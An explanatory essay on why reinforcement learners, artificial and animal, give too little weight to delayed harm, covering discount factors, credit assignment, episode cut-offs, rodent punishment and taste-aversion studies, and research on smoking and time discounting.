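# Why reinforcement learners give too little weight to harm that comes late

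## How reinforcement gives actions their value, and four ways late harm is lost

In reinforcement learning, an animal, a person or a computer program does something, and the consequences change how often the learner does it again. Psychologists have studied this process in animals and people for more than a century, and computer scientists use the same name for a family of methods that train software by trial and error. A known problem in both fields is that learners tend to repeat actions that bring benefits early and harm late, and the harm often does little to stop them when it comes. Smoking, for example, gives pleasure within a minute and causes disease decades later. A fishing fleet sells this year's catch and faces a depleted stock some years later.

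An example of the problem is an action that gives a reward of +1 at once and −10 after a delay of D steps, where a step is one round of acting and seeing what happens. The total is −9 however long the delay, so a learner that weighted all rewards equally would not take the action. *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on short-sighted AI systems, uses a game with the same payoffs, in which an agent that presses a button gets +1 in the current round of play and −10 in the next. The essay compares the game to the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and have two. A child who eats the first marshmallow only misses the second, but an agent that presses the button ends up worse off than if it had done nothing.

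### The terms

Psychologists classify a consequence by its effect on behaviour. A reinforcer makes the behaviour it follows more frequent, and a punisher makes it less frequent. Either can work by adding something or taking something away. For example, *Expanding contingency learning models of aggression in youth* counts the end of a perceived threat as reinforcement if it makes the aggression more likely to recur. Reinforcers and punishers do not have to be food or shocks. *Placebo hypoalgesia induced by operant conditioning* describes an experiment in which tokens and social cues were enough to make people less sensitive to pain.

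Under these definitions, the −10 in the example is a harm whatever the learner does next, but it is a punisher only if the learner then takes the action less often. A delayed harm is damage that an action causes but that arrives long after the action's reinforcer. Such a harm can be severe without punishing the action that caused it.

Machine learning starts from a number instead. The reward is the number an artificial learner receives at each step, and training adjusts the learner so that it accumulates as much reward as possible. Rewards can be negative, so the example is a reward of +1 and, D steps later, a reward of −10. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow an action, usually with the later ones scaled down. The scaling comes from the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward's weight shrinks for each step of delay. Textbooks write it γ. With rₜ for the reward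 at step t, the return is

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

and if nothing else happens, the example action has a return of 1 − 10 × γ^D.

This sum covers one episode, the stretch of interaction over which the learner's return accumulates before a reset. A game of chess is an episode, and so is a conversation with a chatbot. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, points out that the length of such a conversation depends partly on the program and partly on the user.

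A learner has to act before it knows the return, so many learners use a value estimate, which is a prediction of the return that will follow from a situation. These estimates can let a distant harm affect a present choice. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes them as turning a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present. A good estimate for the example action would already be negative when the +1 arrives. Learning such an estimate requires credit assignment, which is working out which earlier action caused a later outcome.

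### Four ways to lose the −10

Discounting can shrink the −10 until it weighs less than the +1. The learner may never link the −10 to the act. The −10 may arrive after the episode has ended. Or it may never enter the learner's reward, because it falls on someone else or nobody measures it.

Of the four, only discounting reflects a preference, because the discount factor sets how much a later loss matters relative to an earlier gain. A learner that misses the link between an action and its later harm has made a mistake about causes. When the episode ends too soon, the harm is left out because somebody chose to stop counting before it arrived. Harm can also be missing from the reward when there is no delay (D = 0), as when a factory fouls a river in the same hour that it makes its profit. An observer who sees only that the learner repeats the action cannot tell these four cases apart.

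### Discounting, in numbers

Exponential discounting, the standard form in machine learning, gives a reward t steps away the weight γ^t. The −10 counts for less than the +1 once 10 × γ^D falls below 1, which happens when D passes ln 10 / (−ln γ). At γ = 0.9 that takes about 22 steps, at 0.99 about 229 and at 0.999 about 2,301. The return of the action at a few delays is:

| Delay D | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
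|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2.49 | −8.04 | −8.90 |
| 50 | +0.95 | −5.05 | −8.51 |
| 250 | +1.00 | +0.19 | −6.79 |
| 2,500 | +1.00 | +1.00 | +0.18 |

Wherever the entry is positive, a learner that maximises its return will take the action, and by its own arithmetic it makes no error.

Making a late harm larger offsets discounting less than one might hope, because the harm's weight shrinks by a constant proportion with each step of delay. At γ = 0.9, a harm of 100 outweighs an immediate reward of 1 for only about 22 steps longer than a harm of 10 does, and even a harm of one million falls below that reward after about 131 steps. How long this takes depends on the length of a step. *Reinforcement Learning* gives a horizon of roughly 2 seconds for γ = 0.95 when each step lasts a tenth of a second. At γ = 0.999, a harm of 10 falls below a reward of 1 after about 2,301 steps, which is under four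 minutes at that step length but more than six years if each step is a day.

Animals and people seem to discount hyperbolically instead, giving an outcome t steps away the weight 1/(1 + k × t), where a larger k means steeper discounting. Value falls quickly at first and slowly later. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, cite evidence for this shape from humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons, though they add that researchers have disputed how accurate it is. Over long delays, hyperbolic discounting gives late harm more weight than exponential discounting does. If k is 1/9, the first step of delay reduces an outcome's weight by 10 per cent, as it does at γ = 0.9. The hyperbolic learner then gives the −10 more weight than the +1 for 81 steps, compared with 22 for the exponential learner.

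Hyperbolic discounting can make a learner reverse its plans. Suppose k is still 1/9 and the harm comes 100 steps after the reward. Ten steps before the opportunity arises, the action is worth about −0.28, so the learner plans to refuse it. When the opportunity arrives, the action is worth +0.17 and the learner takes it. An exponential discounter cannot reverse in this way, because moving both dates closer multiplies both weights by the same factor. Fedus and colleagues give the example that many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, yet would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. A simpler variant, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, uses the exponential curve but multiplies everything that is not immediate by an extra factor, β. With β = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, the +1 reward outweighs the −10 harm once the harm is delayed by more than about 160 steps, compared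 with 229 without β.

Both formulas treat a harm as a gain with the sign reversed, but people often do not. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2014) reviews experiments in which volunteers chose between earlier and later illnesses, pains and losses. People generally discounted monetary losses less than monetary gains. Some did not discount future illness at all, and in most studies between 3 and 10 per cent preferred to have the illness sooner. Many people also chose to get an unavoidable pain over with, apparently because waiting for it is unpleasant. For someone who does not discount the harm, the −10 keeps its full size at any delay, so if they take the action anyway, discounting of the harm is not the reason. Most of the illness choices were hypothetical, and Story and colleagues acknowledge that people may picture their health differently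 when the choice is real.

### Losses that a higher discount factor cannot repair

Now set γ to 1, so that a loss at step 500 weighs as much as a loss today.

Suppose the −10 arrives 50 steps after the action that caused it, well inside the episode. The learner has taken many other actions since then, and it cannot tell from the −10 alone which action was responsible. Marvin Minsky described this difficulty in 1961, when he wrote that a single success rests on a vast number of internal decisions and that the learner has to divide the credit among them. Pignatelli and colleagues illustrate it with a small decision problem in which only the first choice affects the outcome, but a learner that sees only how one run turned out cannot tell which choice mattered. They argue that real feedback is harder to learn from because it is noisy as well as late, and because each action accounts for a smaller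 part of the result in larger tasks. The −10 can also discourage a harmless action that happened to come just before it.

Here the learner's objective gives the harm its full weight, and only the value estimate is wrong. Repeated experience can correct the estimate, though slowly when the penalty comes late. A learner can't get that repeated experience from a fishery that collapses only once.

Late harm is lost in a different way when an episode ends too early. Suppose the learner acts at the start of a 100-step episode and the −10 is due at step 150. The return sums only the rewards in those 100 steps, so it is +1, and it would still be +1 if the harm were a thousand times larger. The length of the delay matters less here than when in the episode the learner acts, since at step 98 a delay of three steps is enough to put the harm past the end. This is not a problem in a board game, because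 clearing the board cancels whatever was about to happen. Outside games, a reset may restart only the counting of rewards while the world carries on, so the −10 still arrives but is left out of the earlier episode's return.

In the last case, the reward leaves out the harm entirely. The learner receives +1 for the action and then only zeros. Even with an endless episode, perfect credit assignment and no discounting, it will take the action every time, because the harm never reduces its total reward. Economists call such harm an externality when it falls on other people, but it can also fall on the learner itself if the designer left out the sensor that would have detected it. The remedy is to change what the reward measures.

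The remedies differ, so a wrong diagnosis wastes effort. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 gives a harm 500 steps away in a long episode enough weight to change the action's return from +0.93 to −5.06. It has no effect if the harm comes at step 150 and the episode ends at step 100. One simple check is to remove the delay. If the learner still takes the action after plenty of practice with the harm and the benefit arriving together, its reward almost certainly doesn't include the harm.

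### Too little by what measure, and why discount at all

The claim that a learner gives late harm too little weight needs a standard of comparison. The simplest is the undiscounted sum of rewards, which puts the example action at −9 whatever the delay. The other is the later judgement of those who bear the harm, including the learner's own future self if it has one. The two standards disagree when the harm falls outside the reward. The undiscounted sum of what the learner received is then +1, which shows no error, and only the judgement of the people living downstream can account for the missing harm of 10. Their judgement can also be skewed, since someone in the middle of a loss may give too little credit to a benefit that came long before.

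Neither yardstick makes all discounting a mistake. One mathematical argument for discounting is that it keeps the return finite. If interaction never ends and γ = 1, a learner that collects 1 per step and one that collects 2 per step both have an infinite return, so the sum cannot rank them. With γ below 1 and bounded rewards, the sum is finite, and a constant reward R comes to R/(1 − γ). This is a reason to discount, but not by any particular amount. A factor of 0.999999 also gives a finite sum, and with it the −10 still outweighs the +1 at delays of up to about 2.3 million steps. As *Reinforcement Learning* notes, a task of known, fixed length can do without discounting, and a task without end can use the average reward per step instead. The average can also miss harm, because a single +1 and a single −10 don't change it over an infinite run. The action affects the average only if the learner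 keeps repeating it.

Discounting also favours speed. At γ = 0.99, a goal worth 1.0 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. Engineers often want that, and Fedus and colleagues add that the size of γ affects how stable training is, so many researchers tune it like any other technical setting. A discount factor chosen this way still determines how much weight the agent gives to late harm, and that weight may not match anyone's actual preference.

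Rationality also doesn't require a constant discount rate. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a low path worth 100, a middle path worth 0 or a high path worth 50. The agent can jump down a level but never climb back. The paper also assigns plausible values to a few routes that mix these paths. No fixed discount factor can reproduce all the values, and trying to fit one ranks the middle path above the low one. From seven axioms of rational choice, the paper then derives a discount factor that varies with the situation and the action. This factor can exceed 1 for a while, making a delayed harm count for more than an immediate one, as long as discounting prevails in the long run.

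Another argument for discounting is that later outcomes are less certain, which is the reason *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) gives for putting immediate rewards first. A harm forecast for 200 steps from now may never happen, but an expected return already multiplies each outcome by its probability, so a discount for the same uncertainty counts it twice. The discount γ^D also shrinks a certain harm by the same factor as a doubtful one.

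The chance of not surviving is a better reason to discount. Suppose the learner faces a fixed risk at every step that it will die or its task will stop. If γ is its chance of getting through one step, its chance of lasting t steps is γ^t, so exponential discounting weights each outcome by the probability that the learner survives to meet it. At γ = 0.99, that probability is about one in ten after 229 steps, which is why a harm of 10 at that point balances an immediate gain of 1. Fedus and colleagues take a similar justification for the hyperbolic curve from a 1998 derivation by Sozou. If the learner does not know the risk, and its beliefs about the risk follow an exponential distribution with mean k, then averaging the survival curves over those beliefs gives 1/(1 + k × t). The curve flattens because a learner that has lasted a long time has probably faced a low risk.

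All of this assumes that the harm can't happen once the learner is gone. A smoker who dies in a road accident at forty won't get lung cancer at sixty, so it is reasonable to discount the cancer by the chance of dying first. But when a fishing fleet goes bankrupt after emptying a fish stock, the damage to the stock remains.

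## Rats and mice: a delayed shock and a delayed sickness

In a laboratory, researchers control both the benefit of an action and the delay before its harm, so they can measure how much the delay weakens the harm's deterrent effect. When rats are choosing food, delaying a mild electric shock by 16 seconds removes most of its deterrent effect. Yet rats and mice learn to avoid a food that made them sick half an hour to several hours after they ate it, often from a single experience. Researchers disagree about why delay matters so much more for the shock than for the sickness.

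### Three pellets and a shock

Liley, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting*, gave ten male and ten female rats a choice of two levers. One lever delivered a single food pellet. The other delivered three pellets straight away and also a mild shock to the feet, either at once or after 4, 8, 12 or 16 seconds. Each session worked through the delays in that order, with twelve trials at each, and finished with twelve trials in which the three pellets came without a shock. The first two trials at each delay offered only one lever at a time, so that the rats could sample both before choosing freely. If a rat took the single pellet, the pause before the next trial grew by the length of the shock delay, so neither choice brought the next meal sooner. Males needed 28 sessions on average before their choices settled, and females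 32. After that, they took the three pellets this often:

| Delay before the shock | Males | Females |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 8.7% |
| 4 seconds | 28.9% | 23.7% |
| 8 seconds | 42.9% | 32.7% |
| 12 seconds | 60.7% | 36.1% |
| 16 seconds | 78.5% | 41.5% |
| No shock at all | 82.8% | 45.0% |

The rats minded the shock, since they mostly avoided it when it came immediately. Even the delayed shock arrived before the next trial began, so no reset separated it from the choice that caused it. The rats therefore either discounted the delayed shock or failed to connect it with the lever.

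To tell these apart, Liley and colleagues measured how much the rats moved while they waited. Rats freeze when they expect pain, and these rats moved less after pressing the punished lever than during a matched wait after pressing the safe one. This suggests that they knew the shock was coming and took the food anyway, which would be discounting. But some rats never chose the punished lever at certain delays, so the researchers averaged movement over all the delays. That average can't show whether the rats expected the shock strongly at 4 seconds and only faintly at 16.

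Liley and colleagues conclude that females discount late punishment less than males do, because the males' choices shifted further as the delay grew. The no-shock trials make this less certain. Females chose the three pellets only 45.0% of the time even when no shock followed, so their choices had less room to rise. At a 16-second delay, females were within four percentage points of their no-shock rate and males were within five of theirs. That delay removed about 94% of the shock's effect in males and 90% in females, if the effect is measured as the drop below the no-shock rate. The shocks may have lowered the females' no-shock rate. The sexes had preferred three pellets equally before the shocks began, and three females never returned to the three pellets after the shocks stopped.

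In a second stage, a light above the punished lever came on when the rat pressed it and stayed on until the shock. Both sexes then chose that lever less. A simple explanation is that the light had itself become a punisher, one that immediately followed the press. If the light had instead worked by helping the rats connect the press to the later shock, it should have helped most at the longest delays, but the researchers detected no change in the shape of the curve. A value estimate can similarly give an artificial learner a negative signal as soon as it acts. Practice may also explain some of the drop in the rats' choices, since the same rats had already completed the version without a light and then trained for ten more days.

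The rats also did a standard test of patience, choosing between one pellet now and three pellets after the same delays of up to 16 seconds. Rats that discounted late food more steeply showed no detectable tendency to discount a late shock more or less steeply (the correlation was −0.05 across 17 rats). This result does not support the idea that a single trait, impatience, governs both, although a test with so few animals could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

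### Sweet food and two kinds of rat

In *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior*, Solinas, Lardeux and colleagues (2024) tested how much shock rats would tolerate to get sugar. The 48 male rats received a sucrose pellet each time they pressed a lever. In the weekly test sessions, the shock that followed each press grew longer after every second pellet. If a rat stopped pressing for five minutes, the shock duration reset to zero and then began increasing again. The delay between press and shock was fixed within each session but varied between sessions, from 0 to 12 seconds.

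The rats accepted a total charge of 0.97 millicoulombs per session with no delay and 8.17 with a 12-second delay. The totals exaggerate the change in behavior because every step up the scale brought a longer shock. The rats pressed a little over twice as often, about 51 times instead of 22. The experiment also settles one doubt about the lever study, in which longer delays always came later in the session, so the order rather than the delay could have explained the result. Solinas and colleagues gave two groups of rats the delays in different orders, and both groups behaved alike.

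Individual rats varied widely around the average. The researchers split them into a half that tolerated immediate shock well and a half that did not. The tolerant rats accepted more shock once the delay reached 3 seconds, and the sensitive rats only at 12. Solinas and colleagues interpret this as a double vulnerability to addiction, in which the animals that mind punishment least also discount it most when it is delayed. However, they compared absolute amounts of shock, which could produce the same pattern without any difference in discounting. If a delay halved the effect of a shock on every rat, each rat would accept twice as much as before, and the absolute increase would be larger for rats that started at a higher level.

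The two halves did not differ in a test of sensitivity to heat, and how hard a rat would work for sugar did not predict how much shock it would accept. On the day after a shock session, the sensitive rats pressed less than the others even though shock was no longer possible, so they lost food without avoiding any harm. Giving late harm more weight is therefore not always an improvement.

### Dread, or a spoiled meal

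Many people choose to get an unavoidable pain over with because they dread waiting for it. If rats feel the same dread, they should prefer an early shock, whereas discounting should make them prefer a late one. One earlier experiment found that rats preferred immediate shocks, and another found that they preferred late ones.

Zech, Schäble and Kalenscher (2022), in *Discounting of Future Rewards and Punishments in Rats*, set dread against discounting in a T-shaped maze. Both arms always led to a shock and to three sugar pellets, and only the timing differed. They ran three experiments with separate groups of 20 to 25 male rats:

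| One arm | The other arm | Chose the first arm |
|---|---|---|
| Shock at 1 s, food at 21 s | Shock at 20 s, food at 21 s | 54.9% |
| Shock at 1 s, food at 2 s | Shock at 20 s, food at 21 s | 51.9% |
| Shock at 1 s, food at 2 s | Shock at 1 s, food at 21 s | 45.1% |

In the first experiment, the rats preferred the early shock, which fits dread but not discounting. In the second, they had no clear preference, although dread and impatience for food both favoured the early arm. In the third, the shocks came at the same time in both arms, so both theories predict that the rats would choose the earlier food, but they chose the later food.

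Zech and colleagues suggest that a shock makes food less attractive when the two come close together in time. The rats in the first and third experiments would then have preferred the arm with the longer gap between shock and food, and those in the second would have had no reason to prefer either arm because the gap was one second in both. This explains all three results, but the researchers proposed it after seeing them. The preferences were also weak, about five percentage points from chance, perhaps partly because the arms often swapped roles between sessions and the rats had to relearn which was which.

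If the idea is right, the rats in the lever experiments may have come back to the three pellets because the meal was no longer spoiled, rather than because a late shock mattered less to them. Liley and colleagues delivered the food at the press, so each extra second of delay also moved the shock a second further from the meal. Zech and colleagues make this argument about an earlier experiment with the same trade-off. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to delay the shock while keeping the time between food and shock fixed. Dread can't have been strong in the lever study, because the rats chose the punished lever more often as the wait grew longer, even though they kept still during it, as frightened rats do.

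### Sickness half an hour after a drink

The classic evidence that animals can learn from very late harm comes from the psychologist John Garcia, whose early experiments used radiation to make rats sick. *Reconceptualized Associative Learning* (Gallistel, 2025) describes how rats tasted something new, received the radiation hours later, and avoided the taste after a single experience. In the lever study, by contrast, a delay of 16 seconds almost eliminated the effect of a shock.

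In *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025) traced how the brain connects a flavour with sickness that comes later. They gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid, which was new to some of the mice and which others had drunk on four earlier days without harm. Thirty minutes after the mice drank, the researchers injected them with lithium chloride, which causes nausea and other symptoms of food poisoning. Two days later, each mouse could choose between the flavour and plain water. The mice that had been new to the flavour now avoided it, while those that already knew it still preferred it to water, even though they had been made sick in the same way.

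The researchers used this difference to find where the brain links the flavour to the sickness. They stained brains for a protein that neurons make after they have been active, at three stages: after the drink, during the sickness and when the mice tasted the flavour again. Only a network centred on the amygdala, a region long associated with emotional learning, responded more to the new flavour than to a familiar one at all three. Hindbrain cells called CGRP neurons carry the sickness signal to the amygdala. When the researchers switched these cells on with laser light half an hour after the drink, without giving any lithium chloride, the mice learned to avoid a new flavour but not a familiar one.

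The amygdala could have bridged the half hour in several ways. Neurons that responded to the flavour might have kept firing until the sickness arrived, or the sickness might have reactivated them. It might instead have activated different neurons that joined the memory later. Zimmerman and colleagues recorded from individual neurons in the central amygdala through all the stages. About 34% responded to the new flavour, compared with 11% for water. Almost all went quieter once the drinking stopped, so continuous firing did not bridge the gap. The sickness signal reactivated the neurons that had responded to the flavour and had little effect on those that had responded to water. The researchers had moved the mice to a different chamber after the drink, so the surroundings were not reminding them of it.

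The flavour neurons that the sickness signal reactivated most strongly also responded more strongly to the flavour days later. In mice that drank the same flavour without getting sick, the neurons' response faded as the flavour became familiar. When the researchers destroyed the CGRP neurons, sickness no longer preferentially reactivated the flavour neurons, and the mice learned less well. It is less clear what marks the flavour neurons for half an hour. New flavours raised the activity of an enzyme called protein kinase A for tens of seconds, and Zimmerman and colleagues suspect that its later effects keep the neurons receptive. They also leave open how well the mechanism would pick out the right flavour if a mouse had tried several.

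The mice avoided the Kool-Aid at the test, which is puzzling if they expected sickness in half an hour and discounted it as steeply as the rats seem to discount a shock. Food poisoning may be far worse than a mild shock, and the mice had water to drink instead. Alternatively, the flavour itself may have become unpleasant, so that the first sip was punishing and there was no delay to discount. According to earlier recordings that Zimmerman and colleagues review, after this kind of learning the taste area of the cortex responds to the flavour more as it does to tastes that animals dislike from birth.

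### A short list of suspects, or a long time between events

Zimmerman and colleagues attribute this learning to a specialised combination of circuits that detect novelty and what they call "built-in priors". Sickness reactivates recent flavours by default, so the brain has only a few possible causes to consider when learning starts. Most of what a mouse does in half an hour is not among them. Other late harms may not come with their possible causes narrowed in this way. For example, this mechanism would not connect a late shock with an earlier lever press.

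Gallistel rejects the idea that poison avoidance is special. He argues that no delay is long or short in itself, and that what matters is how it compares with the usual time between events. His account uses two ratios, one looking forward from the action and the other looking back from the outcome:

forward ratio = average time between outcomes ÷ average time from the action to the next outcome

backward ratio = average time between actions ÷ average time from an outcome back to the latest action

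A ratio near 1 means that the action and the outcome carry almost no information about each other. The larger the ratio, the fewer experiences the animal needs to learn the connection. Gallistel gives the number as roughly k/(ratio − 1), where k is the ratio at which a typical animal learns from one experience. By his estimate, k is around 250 for pigeons and rats in ordinary experiments. Because the ratio divides one time by another, multiplying every interval by a thousand doesn't change it. If one of Garcia's rats had lived for three months without nausea and then became sick three hours after a new taste, the ratio would be about 720, easily high enough for the rat to learn in one trial.

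The best support for this view comes from experiments with long delays and no poison. Gallistel and Shahan kept rats in a chamber for a long time before a lever first appeared. A press then brought food after 2 minutes in one experiment and after 16 minutes in another. Each rat had a control partner that got food at the same times whatever it did. In most pairs, the rat whose presses produced food began pressing more than its partner after the first time they did so. In an older experiment by Lett, rats learned which arm of a maze to choose although the food came an hour later. She took them out of the arm immediately, so nothing in it could act as a bridging cue. A mechanism that only links flavours to sickness cannot explain either result. But both studies used food, so neither shows that a late punisher works as well.

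Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested how the time between rewards or shocks affects how fast mice learn. Thirsty mice heard a short tone and received sugar water about a second later. With one minute between trials, the mice needed an average of 94 trials before they began licking at the tone. With ten minutes between trials they needed about 9, so both groups took about the same total time to learn. Mice that learned to fear a tone showed the same pattern, needing a third as many shocks when the time between shocks was three times as long. The researchers also ruled out some simpler explanations, such as having fewer trials per day or spending longer in the chamber.

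These results only partly support Gallistel. The mice in the sugar-water experiments always waited about a second between tone and reward, so the experiments show that spacing out trials speeds up learning, but not that it makes up for a long delay. The benefit also tapered off. With an hour between trials, the mice needed 3.6 trials, where strict proportion predicted 1.3. And when Burke and colleagues rewarded only half of the tones, the mice needed about half as many rewards as before. They say this contradicts the kind of theory Gallistel defends, which predicts no change. Gallistel disagrees, arguing that the ratio should be calculated from the silent gap between the tone and the reward, which exists only on rewarded trials.

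The fact that mice learn about new flavours and not familiar ones doesn't settle the argument either, because the ratios also change with novelty. If an eight-week-old mouse tastes a flavour for the first time half an hour before it gets sick, the backward ratio is about 2,700. If the mouse has been tasting the flavour daily, the ratio is 48. But these figures count the mouse's whole life in the first case and only the last few days in the second. The choice of which period to count is close to being an adjustable parameter, at least outside an experiment with a clear beginning, though Gallistel says his account has none.

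Gallistel's account suggests that the delayed shock in the lever study may also have deterred the rats less because they had trouble connecting it with the lever. At a delay of 16 seconds, a rat that kept choosing the three pellets would get a shock about every 30 seconds, for a forward ratio of only about 2. With one trial an hour, the ratio would be 225 at the same delay. Spacing the trials this way should make the rats avoid the shock more if they had trouble making the connection, but should make no difference if they were only discounting the shock. The rats moved less while waiting, which favours discounting. Their long training does too, because Gallistel's rule is about how fast animals learn, and around thirty sessions may be enough to learn even a weak connection.

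### Harms that take years

If one-trial learning depends on a specialised mechanism for linking flavours with sickness, it cannot help animals learn about most harms that take years to appear. It is known to work only over delays of hours. If an illness began years after its cause, the animal would, if anything, learn to avoid whatever new food it had eaten on the day it fell ill.

Gallistel says that associated events may be any distance apart, but in practice the length of a life sets a limit. In a life of 80 years, the average time between harms can't be more than 80 years, so if each harm comes 30 years after the act that caused it, the forward ratio is below 3. With k at 250, the learner would need about 150 of these harms to make the connection.

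Habits make delayed harm even harder to learn about, because the backward ratio is measured from the latest act. Someone who smokes every day will have smoked within the past day whether or not the disease appears, so the backward ratio is close to 1 however strong the causal link. Both accounts predict that people will not learn from their own experience that a daily habit does harm decades later.

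The two accounts differ on rare acts. Suppose someone drinks from a particular well once in twenty years and falls ill a month later. The backward ratio is about 240, so on Gallistel's account one illness might be enough to put that person off the well. A mechanism that reactivates only the flavours of a recent meal would not link the illness to the well. None of the rat or mouse experiments described here tested a delay close to a month.

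## Smoking

Nicotine reaches the brain within about 10 to 20 seconds of a puff on a cigarette, but the lung cancer and heart disease that smoking causes usually take decades to appear. One study followed about 34,000 male British doctors from 1951 to 2001, and those who kept smoking died about ten years younger, on average, than those who had never smoked. Later studies of British women and American adults also found a loss of ten years or slightly more. Quitting at 30 saved the doctors almost all of those years, and quitting at 60 saved about three.

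Someone who smokes 20 cigarettes a day for 40 years smokes about 292,000 of them. If smoking shortens that person's life by ten years, the loss averages about 18 minutes per cigarette. The smoker feels the nicotine from every cigarette but may get lung cancer only once, and nobody can tell which cigarettes caused it.

### Relief as well as pleasure

A dependent smoker who goes a few hours without nicotine becomes irritable and restless. Earlier cigarettes caused these withdrawal symptoms, but the next one quickly relieves them, which reinforces smoking. Dali, Poulton and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectories of delay discounting and smoking from adolescence to young adulthood*, list euphoria and relief from withdrawal among the immediate rewards of drug use.

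People's expectations of cigarettes also suggest that relief matters. *Associations of outcome expectancies with smoking* (Pinquart and Scheurle, 2025) combined 215 studies covering about 205,000 people. Of all the beliefs examined, the belief that smoking eases bad feelings correlated most strongly with smoking, at 0.29 on a scale from −1 to 1. Some of the relief may come from the belief itself. In one experiment the paper describes, adolescents felt better after smoking nicotine-free cigarettes they believed were ordinary.

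The belief that smoking damages health had almost no correlation with smoking (−0.03). The expectation that smoking would taste or smell unpleasant, which a smoker can check at once, had a correlation of −0.18. These figures fit the idea that early consequences guide behaviour more than late ones, but they don't prove that smokers ignore disease. If nearly everyone believes that smoking is harmful, that belief can't distinguish smokers from non-smokers very well.

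### Do smokers discount the future more than other people?

One explanation for smoking is that smokers discount the future unusually steeply, so a disease thirty years away has little influence on them. Researchers usually test this by asking a volunteer to choose between, say, $50 now and $100 in six months, then changing the smaller amount until the volunteer has no preference.

Smokers discount more steeply than non-smokers on this test. Story and colleagues report an average difference of 0.57 standard deviations, a figure from *Delayed reward discounting and addictive behavior* (MacKillop, Amlung and colleagues, 2011), which pooled studies of several addictions. If discounting follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, a randomly chosen smoker would discount more steeply than a randomly chosen non-smoker about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

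The real difference may be smaller. When MacKillop and colleagues adjusted for small studies that had probably gone unpublished, the figure for clinical samples of smokers fell to 0.43, which means a randomly chosen smoker would discount later money more steeply than a randomly chosen control about 62% of the time. Large surveys with only one to three questions about money found a difference of just 0.13 across all addictions. MacKillop and colleagues left these surveys out of their main analysis because so few questions measure discounting crudely, which would hide part of any difference. But the surveys also reached far more people than the laboratory studies, so their lower figure may partly reflect a smaller true difference.

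A broader review, *Time-discounting and tobacco smoking* (Barlow, McKee and colleagues, 2016), reached a similar conclusion without estimating an average effect. It covered 69 studies, 54 of which compared people at a single point in time. In 44 of those 54, steeper discounting was associated with smoking or heavier smoking. Most of the 69 studies relied on easily recruited volunteers such as students, and half had 80 participants or fewer. The results were less consistent when the volunteers stood to receive real money.

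In *Impulsivity and cigarette smoking*, Friedel, DeHart and colleagues (2014) found that 32 smokers discounted delayed money, food and entertainment more steeply than 33 non-smokers did. Wanting money now to buy cigarettes can't fully explain this, because nobody can easily trade a future hamburger for a packet of cigarettes.

### Which comes first

Smoking could itself make people less patient, so the better evidence comes from studies that measure discounting before people start. Barlow and colleagues describe one in which researchers followed 947 young people from age 15 to 21. Each additional standard deviation of discounting raised the odds of starting to smoke by 11%.

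Dali and colleagues followed 1,668 young people in England, France, Germany and Ireland from age 14 to 22. Over that time, the share who had never smoked fell from 75% to 24%, and the share who smoked daily rose from 2% to 20%. A 2.7-fold increase in k, the steepness of hyperbolic discounting, raised the rate of moving from never smoking to occasional smoking by 7%. The estimate for moving from occasional to daily smoking was higher, at 9%, but it was less precise and so not statistically significant. Dali and colleagues conclude that discounting predicts who starts smoking but not who goes on to smoke every day, though these estimates only weakly support that contrast.

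Smoking did not detectably change how steeply these young people discounted later, although that estimate was imprecise too. Story and colleagues review evidence suggesting that smoking does affect discounting. In one study, smokers discounted money less steeply after five days in a programme to cut down, while a comparison group who kept smoking showed no change. They also cite studies in which smokers became less patient after going without cigarettes for some hours. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* (2022) gives reason to doubt that this effect of going without is large. It lists increases in the discounting of hypothetical money of 0.42 and 0.64 standard deviations in two studies with about 30 smokers each, but only 0.09 in a study with 128.

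On balance, steep discounting seems to come before smoking, and people who discount steeply seem slightly more likely to start. That doesn't show that steep discounting causes smoking. Story and colleagues note that people with lower incomes and less education tend to discount more steeply, and growing up in hardship could encourage both steep discounting and smoking.

### Money and health

All of this evidence concerns money, food or entertainment, whereas smokers risk their health. People who are impatient about money are often not impatient about health. In the studies that Story and colleagues review, how steeply people discount money correlates only weakly with how steeply they discount health, with correlations between 0.06 and 0.28 in one study.

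Only two of the studies they found compared smokers and non-smokers on health directly. The first tested 30 smokers and 30 people who had never smoked. The smokers discounted future health slightly more, but the difference was too small to rule out chance, while they clearly discounted money more steeply. The second study found no difference for either health or money, so it provides little evidence about whether the two differ. A study of vaccination found a similar pattern. Of the people who did not discount money, 45% accepted a free flu vaccine, compared with 29% of those who did. How much people discounted a flu-like illness made no difference to whether they accepted, and 85% of participants did not significantly discount the illness.

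Smokers also discount losses less than gains. Stein, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Bundling Increases Valuation of Delayed Losses More Than Gains*, asked 302 people who smoked at least ten cigarettes a day about gaining or losing $900. A loss had to be delayed longer than a gain before the smokers gave it half the weight of an immediate one. If smokers treat disease as a loss, a test based on future gains exaggerates how much they discount it.

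There is only weak evidence that people smoke because they discount future disease. Impatience about money predicts smoking modestly, but it may reflect a general tendency or a person's circumstances more than the weight they give to lung cancer. The evidence on health is also weak, because it concerns imaginary illnesses.

### Plans to quit

In the United States, more than half of smokers try to quit nearly every year, and over 90% of those who try start smoking again within 6 to 12 months, according to *Future Thinking Priming Especially Effective at Modifying Delay Discounting Rates*. Steep discounting alone would not explain this, because someone who gave future disease very little weight would have little reason to try quitting.

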